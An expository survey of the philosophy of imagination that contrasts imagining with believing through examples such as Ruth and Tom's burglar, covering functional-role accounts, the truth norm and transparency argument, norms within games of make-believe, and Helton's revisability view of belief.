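# How Imagining Differs from Believing: Truth, Action, Emotion and the Single-Code Hypothesis

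## Imagining and believing, and the terms for comparing them

Believing and imagining are two ways of having something in mind. To believe something is to take it to be the case. To imagine it, in the sense philosophers usually contrast with belief, is to treat it as fictional, which people can do with things they know to be false. Suppose Ruth hears glass break downstairs and believes that there is a burglar in the basement. Her housemate Tom heard nothing, but he is making up a crime story set in their house and imagines that there is a burglar in the basement. Ruth reaches for the phone, while Tom goes on with his story. Both have the same thing in mind, so believing and imagining must differ in some other way, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

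Some uses of the word "imagine" do not concern the contrast between imagining and believing. Kind's *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination* gives the case of a teenager who climbs out of his bedroom window to join his friends while his mother "imagines" that he is asleep. She has a false belief and isn't imagining anything; the speaker uses the word to mark the belief as false. Likewise, if the noise in the basement turns out to be the cat, Tom may tell Ruth that she imagined the burglar. People also call an inventive person imaginative, even when the invention took no imagining. Kind's example is the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, who devised a mirror therapy for phantom pain in amputees and explained the idea by saying that there was a mirror in the lab.

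The grammar of belief narrows the comparison further. One can imagine lava, and one can imagine that lava is flowing, but as Sinhababu points out in *Imagination and Belief*, it makes no sense to talk of believing lava. The comparison therefore concerns imagining *that* something is so, which still includes activities as varied as daydreaming, reading fiction and playing make-believe. Kendall Walton, whose *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) is perhaps the most influential modern book on the subject, asked whether one should spell out what all imaginings have in common, and answered, "Yes, if we can. But I can't."

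### Content, attitude and format

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so the English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A person can believe, doubt, hope or fear that there is a burglar in the basement, and each of these is a different attitude towards the same proposition.

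When comparing belief with imagining, it helps to separate out a third component, format. Myers's *Imaginative Beliefs* describes a representational mental state as a combination of content, attitude and format. The content is the condition under which the representation is true or accurate, here that there is a burglar in the basement. The attitude is the way the mind regards that content. The format is the way the representation encodes it. For example, a photograph and a sentence can both carry the information that a door is open, but they encode it differently. Each of the three can change while the others stay fixed. In Myers's example of a change in format, a mind might encode the belief that it is warm with a discrete concept, WARM, or with an internal quantity that increases with the temperature represented, and either way it would be the belief that it is warm.

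The difference between Ruth and Tom need not be a hidden difference in content, because one person can believe what another pretends. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich point out that if Bill believes that the earth is flat and Sue pretends that it is, they represent the same situation. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner suggested that children keep pretence apart from reality by marking the pretended scenario as "nonreal" or "hypothetical". Nichols and Stich use their example to reject one reading of this suggestion, that beliefs and pretences are about different situations. A single person can also believe and pretend the same thing at once. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, a child at a make-believe tea party watches an adult turn over one of two toy cups. Both cups have been empty all along, so the child both believes and pretends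 that the overturned cup is empty.

David Hume had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He argued that belief cannot consist in a special idea that the mind adds to a conception, because the mind has authority over all its ideas and could add this one at will. People could then believe whatever they pleased, which they plainly cannot.

Tom imagines that there is a burglar in the basement, and he also believes that *in the story* there is a burglar in the basement. This belief differs from the imagining in content as well as in attitude. In *Imagining Stories*, Van Leeuwen distinguishes the two by writing *I* for imagining, *B* for believing, *p* for the proposition and ⟨s⟩ for "in the story". *I p* is then an imagining with the content *p*, while *B* ⟨s⟩ *p* is a belief with a longer content, which may be true even though *p* is false. A person can have the imagining without the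 belief. Van Leeuwen saw a film of *Great Expectations* before reading the novel, so he imagined the convict Magwitch with Robert De Niro's face as he read, but he never believed that Magwitch has that face in the novel. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that imagining is a kind of belief with a suitable content. The more common view is that imagining is a distinct attitude.

### Attitude imagining and imagistic imagining

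"Imagine" can name an attitude or a format, a distinction Van Leeuwen drew in terms that many later writers have adopted. *Attitude imagining* is taking a proposition as fictional, as opposed to believing it. *Imagistic imagining* is representing something by mental imagery, visual or otherwise, whatever attitude one takes to it. The two often occur together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), someone who pictures King's College in flames and takes the scene to be made up is imagining in both ways. So is Tom if he pictures a man with a torch beside the boiler.

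Imagery often occurs without attitude imagining. Someone who reads a news alert that King's College is on fire may believe it and picture the flames. Ruth, too, may picture the man beside the boiler while she waits for the police. In *Imagination and Action*, Van Leeuwen compares avoiding an armchair on the way to the bathroom in the dark with petting an imagined cat. In both cases, an image of something unseen guides the body. Only the petting is make-believe, because the image of the cat belongs to an attitude imagining, while the image of the armchair belongs to a belief about where the chair is.

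Myers makes a bolder claim, that a mental image can itself be a belief. Suppose Madelyn needs a container for leftover soup. She imagines pouring the soup into a large one, sees in the image that it fits, and reaches for the container. Her image is based on how much soup she sees in the pot and what she remembers of the container's size, and it would have been different if she had seen more soup. Myers thinks this is enough to make the image a belief that the soup will fit. Peter Langland-Hassan also thinks that some imagistic imaginings are beliefs, but only when the image is accompanied by a second, non-imagistic state. On either account, knowing that someone has a mental image doesn't settle whether they believe or merely imagine what it shows.

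Attitude imagining without imagery is more disputed. Reading *The Lord of the Rings*, one can imagine that elves live forever, and Van Leeuwen remarks that doing this in mental images "would take too long". One can also imagine, in his other example from Tolkien, that Galadriel is just slightly smarter than Elrond, which no picture of the two could show. Most recent philosophers accept such cases. Kind does not, and argues that only an account built on imagery can explain why imagining is directed at its object, why it is something we actively do and why there is something it feels like. Evidence from people with aphantasia, who report that they cannot form mental images, does not yet settle the dispute, because psychologists disagree about whether they lack imagery altogether or have imagery too weak or too deeply unconscious to notice. The comparison with belief does not depend on the answer.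 Even if all imagining needs imagery, Ruth's belief can come with the same imagery as Tom's imagining, so imagery alone cannot distinguish them.

### Supposing and pretending

To suppose something is to represent it hypothetically, usually in order to work out what would follow. A locksmith may say, "Suppose there is a burglar in the basement; how did he get in?" Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft count supposition as a kind of attitude imagining. Others distinguish the two. Richard Moran holds that imagining tends to stir feeling and supposing does not. Tamar Gendler observes that people resist imagining that female infanticide is right, though they can suppose it for the sake of an argument. There is no general agreement on how to draw the distinction. But supposing resembles imagining in the respect that matters most for a contrast with belief, because the locksmith can suppose there is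 a burglar without believing there is one.

Many writers treat pretending as outward behaviour. Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, note that some authors use "imagination" and "pretense" interchangeably, while others use the first for what happens in the mind and the second for what people do. On the second usage, most philosophers agree that one can imagine without pretending, as Tom does while he lies still, and a few think that one can also pretend without imagining. Nichols and Stich collected examples of adult pretence by asking college students to act out scenes in a lab room, such as being home alone at night and hearing "a suspicious noise in the basement". A student who tiptoes to the door in response is pretending, but whether she must also be imagining a burglar is a question about the mental states behind her behaviour.

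### Functional role and the "boxes"

Philosophers and cognitive scientists mostly compare attitudes by their *functional role*, meaning what typically causes a state and what the state typically causes. Functionalism is the view that this role makes a mental state the kind of state it is. Schwitzgebel, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), gives the example of a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and may work by magnetic tape or by laser. It is a hard drive because it goes into certain states when a computer prompts it and gives the right outputs when prompted again. The role of a mental state likewise has a backward-looking part, its causes, and a forward-looking part, its effects. For Ruth's belief, the sound of breaking glass is one of the causes, and her reaching for the phone is one of the effects.

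Much of the literature on imagination uses diagrams of boxes and arrows to show functional roles. Nichols and Stich assume that having a belief or a desire means having a representation with the right content stored in the right way. If Ruth has a representation with the content *there is a burglar in the basement* in her Belief Box, she believes that there is one, whereas if it were in her Desire Box, she would want there to be one. Arrows show how the boxes interact with the rest of the mind. Perception and inference put representations into the Belief Box. Systems that monitor the body produce some desires, such as the desire to drink. A practical reasoning system uses both boxes to form further goals and decide which to act on, then passes the decision to the systems that control movement. Nichols and Stich add another box for imagined representations, the Possible World Box, which later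 writers call the imagination box.

To prevent misunderstanding, users of the box notation have explained that putting states in one box means that they share a cluster of causal properties that other states lack. The states need not share a place in the brain, and they may still differ from each other in systematic ways. Nichols and Stich also don't assume that the representations resemble sentences. A brain scan showing imaginings spread over many regions would therefore not count against a separate imagination box, but evidence that imaginings have exactly the same causes and effects as beliefs would, because the separate box would then mark no difference.

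### The functional profile of belief

Sinhababu takes from Schwitzgebel a standard three-part account of the role a state must play to count as a belief.

- **Inference.** Beliefs produce and remove other beliefs according to the logical relations between their contents. If Ruth believes that there is a burglar in the basement, believes that if there is one then someone has broken a window, and attends to both thoughts, she will typically come to believe that someone has broken a window. People also strongly tend not to believe contradictions once they notice them.
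- **Perception.** When someone perceives that something is so and attends to it, she typically comes to believe it. If Ruth goes downstairs, switches on the light and sees a cat among broken jars, she will come to believe that a cat is there.
- **Action.** A person who desires some outcome and believes that an action would make it more likely has some motivation to perform the action. Ruth wants the burglar gone and believes that a call to the police would help, so she has a motive to call.

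Schwitzgebel lists a fourth relation, which is that people typically assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity. Sinhababu treats this as a special case of the third relation, because asserting is an action. Myers works with a similar profile but sets stricter conditions in two places. On this account, beliefs must respond to evidence in general, which includes giving way to strong evidence against them. They must also be widely available for reasoning, so a representation cut off from the rest of a person's thinking would not be a belief.

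A belief has these effects only typically, because what it leads someone to do depends on what else she believes and wants. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off rain and wants to stay dry. Schwitzgebel mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but has good reason not to say so. The silence does not show that the belief is missing. Similarly, if Ruth lies frozen in bed, she still believes that there is a burglar. The profile describes what a belief tends to do across many circumstances, so one missing effect is weak evidence that the belief is absent.

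### Normative and functional answers

Accounts of the difference between believing and imagining fall into two main families. Normative accounts hold that belief, unlike imagining, is subject to a truth norm, a standard on which an attitude is correct only if its content is true. If the basement holds only a cat, Ruth's belief is mistaken, but Tom has made no mistake by imagining something else. Functional accounts distinguish the two attitudes by their causes and effects. Ruth's belief came from hearing a noise and moves her to call the police, while Tom's imagining came from his wish to make up a story and doesn't move him to call anyone.

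A philosopher can accept both kinds of claim. Liao and Gendler describe belief and imagination as differing in both ways, and someone who thinks a truth norm is essential to belief has named only one necessary condition, which leaves room for a functional account of the rest. The inference about the broken window shows how the claims differ. For a functionalist, Ruth's two beliefs typically *cause* her to believe that someone has broken a window. Nick Zangwill, on the normative side, holds that it is part of the essence of belief that someone in her position *should* believe it. If a creature hardly ever drew such conclusions, it would be doubtful on the functional account whether it had beliefs, while on the normative account it might still have beliefs but often fail to form the ones it should.

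## The truth norm as the mark of belief

Philosophers who use the truth norm to distinguish belief from imagining often say that belief aims at truth, a phrase Bernard Williams introduced in 1973. Whether this aim can distinguish the two depends on what the aim is. Proposals range from an intention of the believer to a standard built into the concept of belief.

### Direction of fit

A related idea, direction of fit, concerns what should change when an attitude and the world don't match. If Ruth believes there is a burglar and there isn't, she should change her belief. If she wants the basement to be empty and it isn't, the basement should change, not her desire. Belief therefore has a mind-to-world direction of fit, and desire has a world-to-mind one.

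It is less clear where imagining belongs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* notes that there is no undisputed account of direction of fit, and the answer varies with the account. One popular version divides attitudes into cognitive ones, which treat their content as true, and conative ones, which treat it as something to be made true. Shah and Velleman's *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) uses this version and classes assuming, supposing and imagining as cognitive, along with belief. Tom treats it as true, for the purposes of his story, that a burglar is there. He is not trying to make it true. So on this version, direction of fit separates both Ruth's belief and Tom's imagining from desire, but not from each other.

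If direction of fit is instead about what *should* change, Tom's imagining seems to have no direction of fit, because nothing needs to change when the basement turns out to be empty. This version distinguishes imagining from belief, but only by assuming the truth norm, namely that beliefs ought to match the facts and imaginings need not.

### What the aim might be

Philosophers who say that belief aims at truth usually mean that this aim is part of what belief is, and that no other attitude has it. The aim could be part of the concept of belief or part of the nature of belief itself. Being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor, so anyone who understands the concept knows that bachelors are unmarried. Being H₂O is part of the nature of water but not of the concept, since people can have the concept of water without knowing any chemistry.

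One proposal is that belief's aim is an intention. *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination* (Sinhababu 2013) begins with John Urmson, who asked in 1967 how remembering a past event differs from imagining it. Urmson answered that they differ in what would count as success, not in whether the event took place, since a person can imagine something that really happened. A lawyer who goes over a trial in his mind is remembering if it matters whether he really conducted the defence that way, and imagining if the story only has to be lifelike or interesting. His intention decides which standard applies. Lloyd Humberstone similarly proposed in 1992 that believing that p requires a background intention that the attitude succeed only if p is true. He left open whether having this intention is enough for belief.

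Most beliefs, however, don't seem to involve an intention. Ruth heard glass break and at once believed that someone had broken in. J. David Velleman's 2000 account allows for this. He uses "acceptance" for any attitude of regarding a proposition as true, and holds that to believe that p is to accept p with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. The aim is sometimes the person's own intention, but more often it belongs to a cognitive system that natural selection or education has designed to keep the person's acceptances true.

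A Harvard course handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), collects Rosen's objections to this account. In one, a history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil intends to imagine only what is true, so he accepts things with the aim Velleman describes, but his imagining doesn't thereby become a belief. The handout suggests the reply that the pupil is only forming mental images, not accepting anything. But he could imagine things about the battle that no image shows, such as what the commanders hoped for. In another objection, Rosen describes a world that came into existence fifteen years ago with creatures like us in it. Nothing designed their cognitive systems, yet they plainly seem to have beliefs.

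David Owens (2003) compared belief with guessing. A guesser also aims at truth, and a false guess is a failure, but guessing is not believing. Unlike a believer, a guesser can weigh truth against other goals and decide when to stop thinking and guess. A large reward for believing that it isn't sunny today may give someone a reason to *try* to believe it, but it carries no weight when she considers whether to believe it. Some defenders of the view that belief aims at truth reply that this aim can be weighed against others, and Shah and Velleman point out that a guess may be an act, whereas a belief is a state.

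Velleman had hoped to derive belief's standard of correctness from its aim, so that a false belief would be incorrect because it missed its target. He gave this up in response to Nishi Shah's objections that how an attitude ought to turn out need not follow from how the mind controls it. In their joint paper, they treat the standard of correctness and the way the mind regulates belief as independent. To think of an attitude as a belief, they argue, is both to think of it as truth-regulated, meaning that it responds at least to some extent to evidence of truth, and to hold it to the standard of being correct if and only if it is true.

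### The transparency argument

The main argument for including the standard of correctness starts from what happens when people consider whether to believe something. It has four steps.

1. Believing that p, assuming that p and imagining that p are all ways of regarding p as true.
2. The only way to settle whether to believe that p is to settle whether p. Settling whether p does not settle whether to assume or imagine it.
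3. Truth-regulation alone cannot explain this difference.
4. The best explanation is that the concept of belief includes the standard of being correct if and only if true.

If the first step is right and all three attitudes involve regarding p as true, something else must distinguish belief. Shah and Velleman think it cannot be the way belief motivates action, a claim that relies on Velleman's disputed argument from children's pretend play. Their main argument does not need this claim, because they say that even if belief did motivate action in its own way, people would not know this simply by having the concept of belief.

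Step 2 describes *transparency*, in which the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true. When a president announces that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener who wonders, "Should I believe that?" finds herself asking whether Iraq has the weapons, and the answer settles both questions. Likewise, if Ruth tells Tom that there is a burglar in the basement, he decides whether to believe her by asking whether there is one. But nothing he learns about the basement will decide whether he should put a burglar in his story.

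Shah and Velleman argue that transparency is compatible with Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God on the ground that the belief is in one's interest. As Pascal recognised, someone who accepts the wager still has to take steps to bring the belief about. Shah and Velleman also distinguish transparency from a similar feature of the question whether one *already* believes something. A nervous passenger may settle what to believe by concluding that the plane is safe, yet find that he still believes it will crash. Even with these clarifications, some philosophers, such as Conor McHugh, deny that deliberation about belief is transparent.

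The third step is a dilemma about how much sensitivity to evidence the concept of belief requires. A weak requirement allows for beliefs influenced by wishful thinking, but it would also let a person considering whether to believe something treat its truth as one relevant point among several, which is incompatible with transparency. A stronger requirement would explain transparency, but then a belief produced partly by wishful thinking would not count as a belief.

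A standard of correctness avoids the dilemma because people apply it only when they use the concept of belief. Someone who asks whether to *believe* that p is already thinking of an attitude that would be correct only if p is true, so she considers only whether p is true. Many beliefs form without anyone asking this question, and desire can influence those beliefs. Critics object that norms don't usually move people so reliably, since a person can accept a norm without being motivated to follow it. Shah and Velleman reply that they assume only the weaker claim that one cannot sincerely apply a norm to an attitude while trying to make the attitude fit a competing norm.

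On their view, applying the standard means taking a practical stance, a disposition to follow that norm and not others, rather than discovering a further fact about the attitude. They give the example of a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived some chances to be proved wrong, and it also motivates the philosopher in his work. They argue that no further fact about the philosopher settles whether he has a belief or a useful fantasy, and that he must decide whether to hold the view to the standard of truth. In such a case, only the truth norm separates believing from imagining.

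### Priscilla and the fantasies of being loved

Sinhababu groups these proposals as the "norm-application theory". As he reads them, they all count a representation as a belief only if the person has some further attitude that holds it to the standard of truth. He argues that people can have beliefs without such an attitude, and that they can have the attitude towards a representation without believing it.

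Priscilla, a convinced pragmatist, thinks that truth doesn't matter to what she should believe or imagine, and that she ought to have whatever representations are most useful. If belief required holding a representation to a truth norm, she would have no beliefs, which is very hard to accept. She may have a poor theory of belief, but she still believes that she is in her kitchen and that it is Tuesday. Sinhababu adds the case of Oliver, who still has beliefs after he reads that positive thinking prevents cancer and replaces his truth norm with a norm of optimism.

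One could reply that Priscilla and Oliver still accept the truth norm without realising it, as they show by forming depressing beliefs when the evidence for those beliefs is strong. Sinhababu objects that if the way people form beliefs reveals the norms they accept, then someone who lapses into wishful thinking must accept a norm that permits it, whatever she says. A defender could answer that only the overall pattern counts, and that Priscilla nearly always follows the evidence. But then the pattern would be enough to show that she has beliefs, and there would be no need to suppose that she accepts a norm.

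In the converse case, a man decides that it is unjust to imagine that others love him when they don't, so he adopts the rule that he may represent others as loving him only if they do. He believes that a certain woman doesn't love him, but he gets carried away and vividly imagines that she does. He holds this representation to a truth norm and has broken it, but he still doesn't believe that she loves him. In his other discussion of the case, Sinhababu adds that the man might feel guilty while he fantasises. The guilt would make no sense if he believed that she loved him, because he would then think that he was keeping to his rule.

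If the theory required a person to follow the norm successfully, and not merely accept it, there could be no false beliefs, since a false belief breaks the truth norm. The requirement also would not distinguish imagining from belief in a man who keeps to his rule. Suppose the woman does love him, he knows it, and he imagines that she loves him while picturing their next meeting. Like the child at Leslie's tea party, he both believes and imagines the same thing. His imagining is true and he holds it to a truth norm, yet it remains distinct from his belief.

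### The concept of belief or the state of believing

These cases clearly count against Urmson and Humberstone, who placed the norm in the believer's own intentions. It is less clear whether they count against Shah and Velleman, who claim only that *thinking of* an attitude as a belief involves applying the norm. Shah and Velleman say in a footnote that toddlers and animals have beliefs but, lacking the concept of belief, apply no norm to them.

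Sinhababu knows that Shah and Velleman strictly require the truth norm only of the person who attributes the belief. He reads them more strongly because they also say that people generally defer to others about what those others believe. If Priscilla applies no truth norm to her own states, observers who defer to her shouldn't apply one either. But Shah and Velleman limit this deference. Suppose a man says he is only assuming the worst about his medical tests, but shows no interest in the results. They think an observer may reasonably conclude that he believes the news will be bad. Similarly, an observer could see that Priscilla's states respond to evidence, and could then hold those states to the standard of truth and call them beliefs. On this reading, she is not a counterexample.

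Priscilla is still awkward for Shah and Velleman because, unlike a toddler, she talks fluently about her own beliefs while denying that truth matters to them. They would have to say either that she applies the norm without noticing or that she doesn't fully grasp the concept of belief. The man who keeps to his rule about love is a more serious problem. He regards what he imagines as true, regulates his imagining for truth, and holds it to a truth norm, so it seems to meet every condition in their account of the concept of belief. They could answer that his norm comes from a moral scruple, not from the concept of imagining, and that he could therefore drop it and go on imagining. That is plausible, but it assumes that something other than the norm already made the attitude an imagining.

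Restricting the thesis to the concept also limits what the norm can explain. Shah and Velleman accept that psychologists who study belief are probably studying truth-regulated acceptance, the part of the concept that describes how a state behaves. If so, Ruth's state and Tom's differ in an ordinary case because they respond differently to evidence, and a state's response to evidence is part of its functional role. The norm makes the difference only in borderline cases, such as that of the philosopher and his adversary.

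Other normativists, including Ralph Wedgwood, hold that a belief is essentially *subject to* a truth norm, whether or not the believer accepts it. Priscilla poses no difficulty for this view, because a person can be subject to a norm that she rejects. Sinhababu himself holds that truth is the norm of belief regardless of anyone's attitudes, just as moral norms are often thought to hold regardless of them. But normativists still have to explain why the norm applies to Priscilla's belief that it is raining and not to her daydream that it is snowing. If it does so because the two states have different causes and effects, the norm follows from the difference between believing and imagining and doesn't create it. A normativist could reply that the norms determine which causes and effects are proper to belief. Sinhababu allows that this might be right, but he objects to the idea that the thinker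 must also *accept* the norms.

He also doubts that accepting a norm could explain the functional differences. Beliefs combine with other beliefs to produce new ones, but they don't combine in the same direct way with imaginings. This is hard to explain by saying that states interact only when the thinker holds them to the same norm, because beliefs also combine with desires to produce actions, and nobody holds desires to a truth norm.

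### How much the norm demands

The truth norm is hard to state. The obvious version is that a person ought to believe that p if and only if p is true. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi showed in 2007 that both halves of this version have problems. The first half says that if p is true, she ought to believe it, which would require her to believe infinitely many truths, some too complex for anyone to grasp. The second half says that if p is false, she has no obligation to believe it, which is too weak because it doesn't forbid her from believing it.

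If the norm applies only to propositions that a person has considered, it no longer requires her to believe every truth. It still has trouble with what philosophers call blindspots, such as the proposition that there are no believers. If that proposition were true, the norm would require anyone who considered it to believe it. But as soon as she did, it would be false and the requirement would lapse.

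Daniel Whiting (2010) proposed a permissive version of the norm, that a person *may* believe that p if and only if p is true. This forbids false beliefs without demanding any true ones. Shah and Velleman also regard correctness as permissive. But Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) point out in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief* that a permissive norm is too weak to explain transparency. Suppose Ruth considers the evidence and concludes that there is a burglar. Under the norm, she may believe it, but she could still ask whether the belief would be too painful, or disloyal to the friend who installed the locks. If belief is transparent, no such question remains once she has concluded that there is a burglar.

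Shah and Velleman had already argued that anyone considering whether to believe something is committed to believing it if doing so would be correct, which turns the permission into a requirement. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof answer that this commitment, rather than the norm, then explains transparency. If deliberation allows a person to reject a belief because it would be harmful, whether to believe it stays an open question even after she has settled whether it is true. If deliberation by its nature excludes such reasons, that nature explains transparency and the norm is not needed to explain it.

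They also consider the reply that the norm forbids withholding belief once a person has settled that p. They answer with Jane Friedman's observation that people can withhold belief for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as thinking it morally corrupt to have any opinions about Middle East politics. They think McHugh's version of the norm, on which true beliefs are good and false ones bad, does no better, because it specifies only how good a belief is if someone has it. Excellent safe-cracking skills are good in a safe-cracker, but that gives no one else a reason to take a course in safe-cracking.

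Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof keep the standard of correctness but treat it as non-normative. Parking regulations and the specifications for a well-made spanner also set standards, and something can fall short of them without anyone having done what they ought not to do. They hold that belief has a standard of this kind, that people endorse it when they deliberate, and that this endorsement explains transparency. Sullivan-Bissett derives the standard from the biological function of belief. If Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof are right, the argument for a truth norm is much weaker. Ruth's belief would still differ from Tom's imagining, because it falls short of a standard that does not apply to his imagining.

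Some philosophers think that truth is too low a standard and that belief aims at knowledge. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, describes belief as roughly the attitude of treating something as if one knew it. In one of his examples, John sees a zebra at the zoo, unaware that most of the other animals there are disguised farm animals. His belief that the animal is a zebra is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, and Williamson thinks that John needs an excuse for holding it. Critics reply that any fault lies in John's background beliefs, such as his belief that the animals nearby are what they appear to be. Velleman preferred truth as the aim because he thought that a knowledge aim could not explain why even an unjustified true belief is correct.

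A knowledge norm may be easier to state. In *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, Swindlehurst defends the rule that someone who considers whether p ought to believe it if she is in a position to know it, and ought not to if she isn't. Here, being in a position to know that p means that if she believed it, she would know it. Nobody is in a position to know a blindspot, since believing it would make it false, so the rule never requires anyone to believe one. Swindlehurst accepts the drawback that someone in a position to know something may not be in a position to know what follows from it, which requires an unusual logic.

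Whether the standard for belief is truth or knowledge matters little for the contrast with imagining. Tom does nothing wrong by imagining a burglar, even though he is in no position to know that there is one. The choice of standard matters more for the contrast with guessing, because a lucky guess is true but is not knowledge.

### Whether false belief is always wrong

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that no special norm applies to beliefs. He accepts that people often ought to seek the truth, but always for moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, but this no more requires a special norm for belief than the duty to drive carefully requires a special norm for cars. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief when nothing of value is at stake, as with a belief about the number of blades of grass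 on his lawn. He gives the example of John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, so he skips the test and goes on believing that he is healthy. The truth would only distress him. Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong, even though his belief is false and unjustified. Calling the belief unjustified doesn't imply that John ought to give it up, just as calling a chess move the best one available doesn't imply that a player ought to make it if winning has no value and would badly upset the opponent.

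Normativists reply that Papineau takes beliefs for granted, when without a truth norm there would be none to evaluate. In response he imagines a community of "schmelievers", who have states that track the truth, arise from perception and guide action just as beliefs do. Their society has no general rule requiring these states to be true, and its members are not sensitive to any such rule. Perhaps the word "belief" doesn't apply to these states, but Papineau argues that this wouldn't mean the schmelievers ought to live differently. That a community upholds a norm is a fact about its practices, and doesn't determine whether anyone ought to comply. He says evolution explains why people match their beliefs to the evidence, just as it explains why they blink when something flies towards the eye. People can't help doing either, but if someone could win a bet by not blinking, it would be false that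 she ought to blink.

This argument mainly challenges philosophers who think that the truth norm states a fact about what people ought to believe. It is less of a problem for Shah and Velleman, who hold that applying the norm means taking up a practical stance and don't claim that there is a normative fact behind it. The schmelievers create a different difficulty for them. A schmeliever who hears glass break will call the police, but one who is making up a crime story will not. Schmelievers therefore seem to have the same two kinds of state as Ruth and Tom, without a truth norm to separate them. A normativist can reply that this is not the distinction between belief and imagining, but the disagreement is then partly about which states to call "belief".

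### Norms on imagining

Imagining can have standards of its own, contrary to what the discussion so far suggests. As Walton described, novels and games of make-believe have rules about what participants are to imagine. Sinhababu notes that such rules also govern which real facts may fill in an imagined scene.

*Belief-Like Imagining and Correctness* (Chasid 2021) adapts an example from Walton. Greg and Eric are hiking through a forest, playing a game in which tree stumps are bears. Greg points to a shape in the distance, and both imagine a bear there. When they get closer, they see that it is a boulder. "False alarm," says Greg, and they stop imagining a bear there. Under the game's rules, no bear was ever there. If they walk past a stump without noticing it, the game contains a bear that neither of them imagines. So imagining something in a game does not make it true in the game, just as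 believing something does not make it true. Chasid concludes that imaginings "mimic" beliefs. They are not literally correct or incorrect, but the imaginer takes them to be true or false in an imaginary world. *A Puzzle about Imagining Believing* (Chasid 2022) compares the two by their aims, with imagining aiming at the fictionally true as belief aims at the true.

Chasid uses the case of Greg and Eric's parents to answer the objection that only beliefs are at work here, and that the boys have simply changed their minds about what is true in the game. The parents are walking with them and know the rules but aren't imagining anything. They also stop believing that the game has a bear at that spot, but they feel none of the boys' relief. They may even be annoyed, because the boys might now refuse to go home without fighting a bear.

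Imagining within the game even has something like transparency, but only while the player keeps to the rules. He then decides whether to imagine a bear at some spot by asking whether there is a stump there. Greg may know that there is a stump behind him, and so a bear in the game, and still imagine that nothing is there so that he can enjoy being surprised when he turns round. Mary, another of Chasid's characters, is rereading a murder mystery. She knows that in the story the delivery man is the killer, but as she follows the early chapters she again imagines that the butler did it. She has made no error, since the book invites her to read it this way. A detective who knew that a real butler was innocent could not excuse believing him guilty in the same way.

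The pupil who imagines Waterloo is in a similar position. If he gets the battle wrong, Chasid's account implies that he has failed to follow his teacher's instruction. He would also have failed if the teacher had asked for a false version and he had imagined the true one. The standard depends on the task. When Tom makes up his story, he can decide that the noise in the basement was only a cat, and imagining a cat will then fit the story better than imagining a burglar. Ruth cannot change the standard for her belief in this way, because whatever she is doing, her belief is correct only if it matches what is in the basement.

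## Evidence, the will and the separation of the two states

When Ruth goes downstairs and finds only a cat, she stops believing that there is a burglar, but Tom can look at the same cat and go on imagining one. Sinhababu observes that imagining departs from present experience much more easily than belief does. Readers of novels imagine the characters instead of the pages in front of them, whereas people usually need a reason to doubt what their senses present. Many philosophers conclude that a state must respond to evidence to be a belief.

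### How far beliefs must respond to evidence

It is hard to say how responsive to evidence a belief must be. People tend to seek out evidence for what they already think and neglect the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. If beliefs had to follow the evidence closely, many states ordinarily called beliefs would not qualify. In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton (2020) therefore requires only that believers be able to revise their beliefs. On this "revisability view", someone who believes that p and has strong evidence against p can revise the belief using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has, though she may have little inclination to do so. Revising a belief means weakening it, suspending it or giving it up, and it need not be voluntary, just as people recognise a friend's voice without deciding to. The view sets no condition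 on how beliefs form.

Helton's argument has three steps.

1. If someone believes that p and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence that p is false, rationality obliges her to revise the belief, although other obligations may outweigh this one.
2. If rationality obliges someone to revise a mental state, she is able to revise it with her present mechanisms and skills.
3. So anyone who believes that p and has such evidence is able to revise the belief.

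The first step relies on ordinary judgements about cases. For example, a parent who believes that her child did not shoplift, and then watches footage of the child doing it, ought to change her mind. Papineau would presumably reject this step, since he thinks that calling a belief unjustified does not imply that anyone ought to give it up. The second step is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier statement of the argument, supports it with the example of a two-month-old baby, who has no rational obligation to notice that a drawing of the human body is inaccurate. Similarly, a person who can't read Mandarin has no obligation to notice that a Mandarin text contradicts its English translation.

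The parent may still believe that her child is innocent after watching the footage. Helton explains how such a stubborn state can be a belief by comparing it to a fragile glass wrapped in padding, which remains fragile even though the padding keeps it from breaking. Strong feeling may mask the ability to revise a belief in the same way. People often change their minds to relieve the discomfort of noticing that two of their views conflict, but the parent may find this discomfort easier to bear than the thought that her child is a thief.

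An experiment by Schwind and colleagues (2012) shows that some stubborn views do keep this ability. Participants rated their support for or opposition to using medicine to improve healthy people's abilities, then chose one of eight short arguments to read. Most chose an argument on their own side, and their views hardly changed. Participants whom the researchers encouraged to read an argument for the other side moderated their views. We can't assume the same of the parent, whose view has much more feeling behind it, and Helton acknowledges that testing such cases directly would raise practical and ethical problems. If no evidence could ever change the parent's mind, even if her feelings changed, then on Helton's account she does not believe that her child is innocent.

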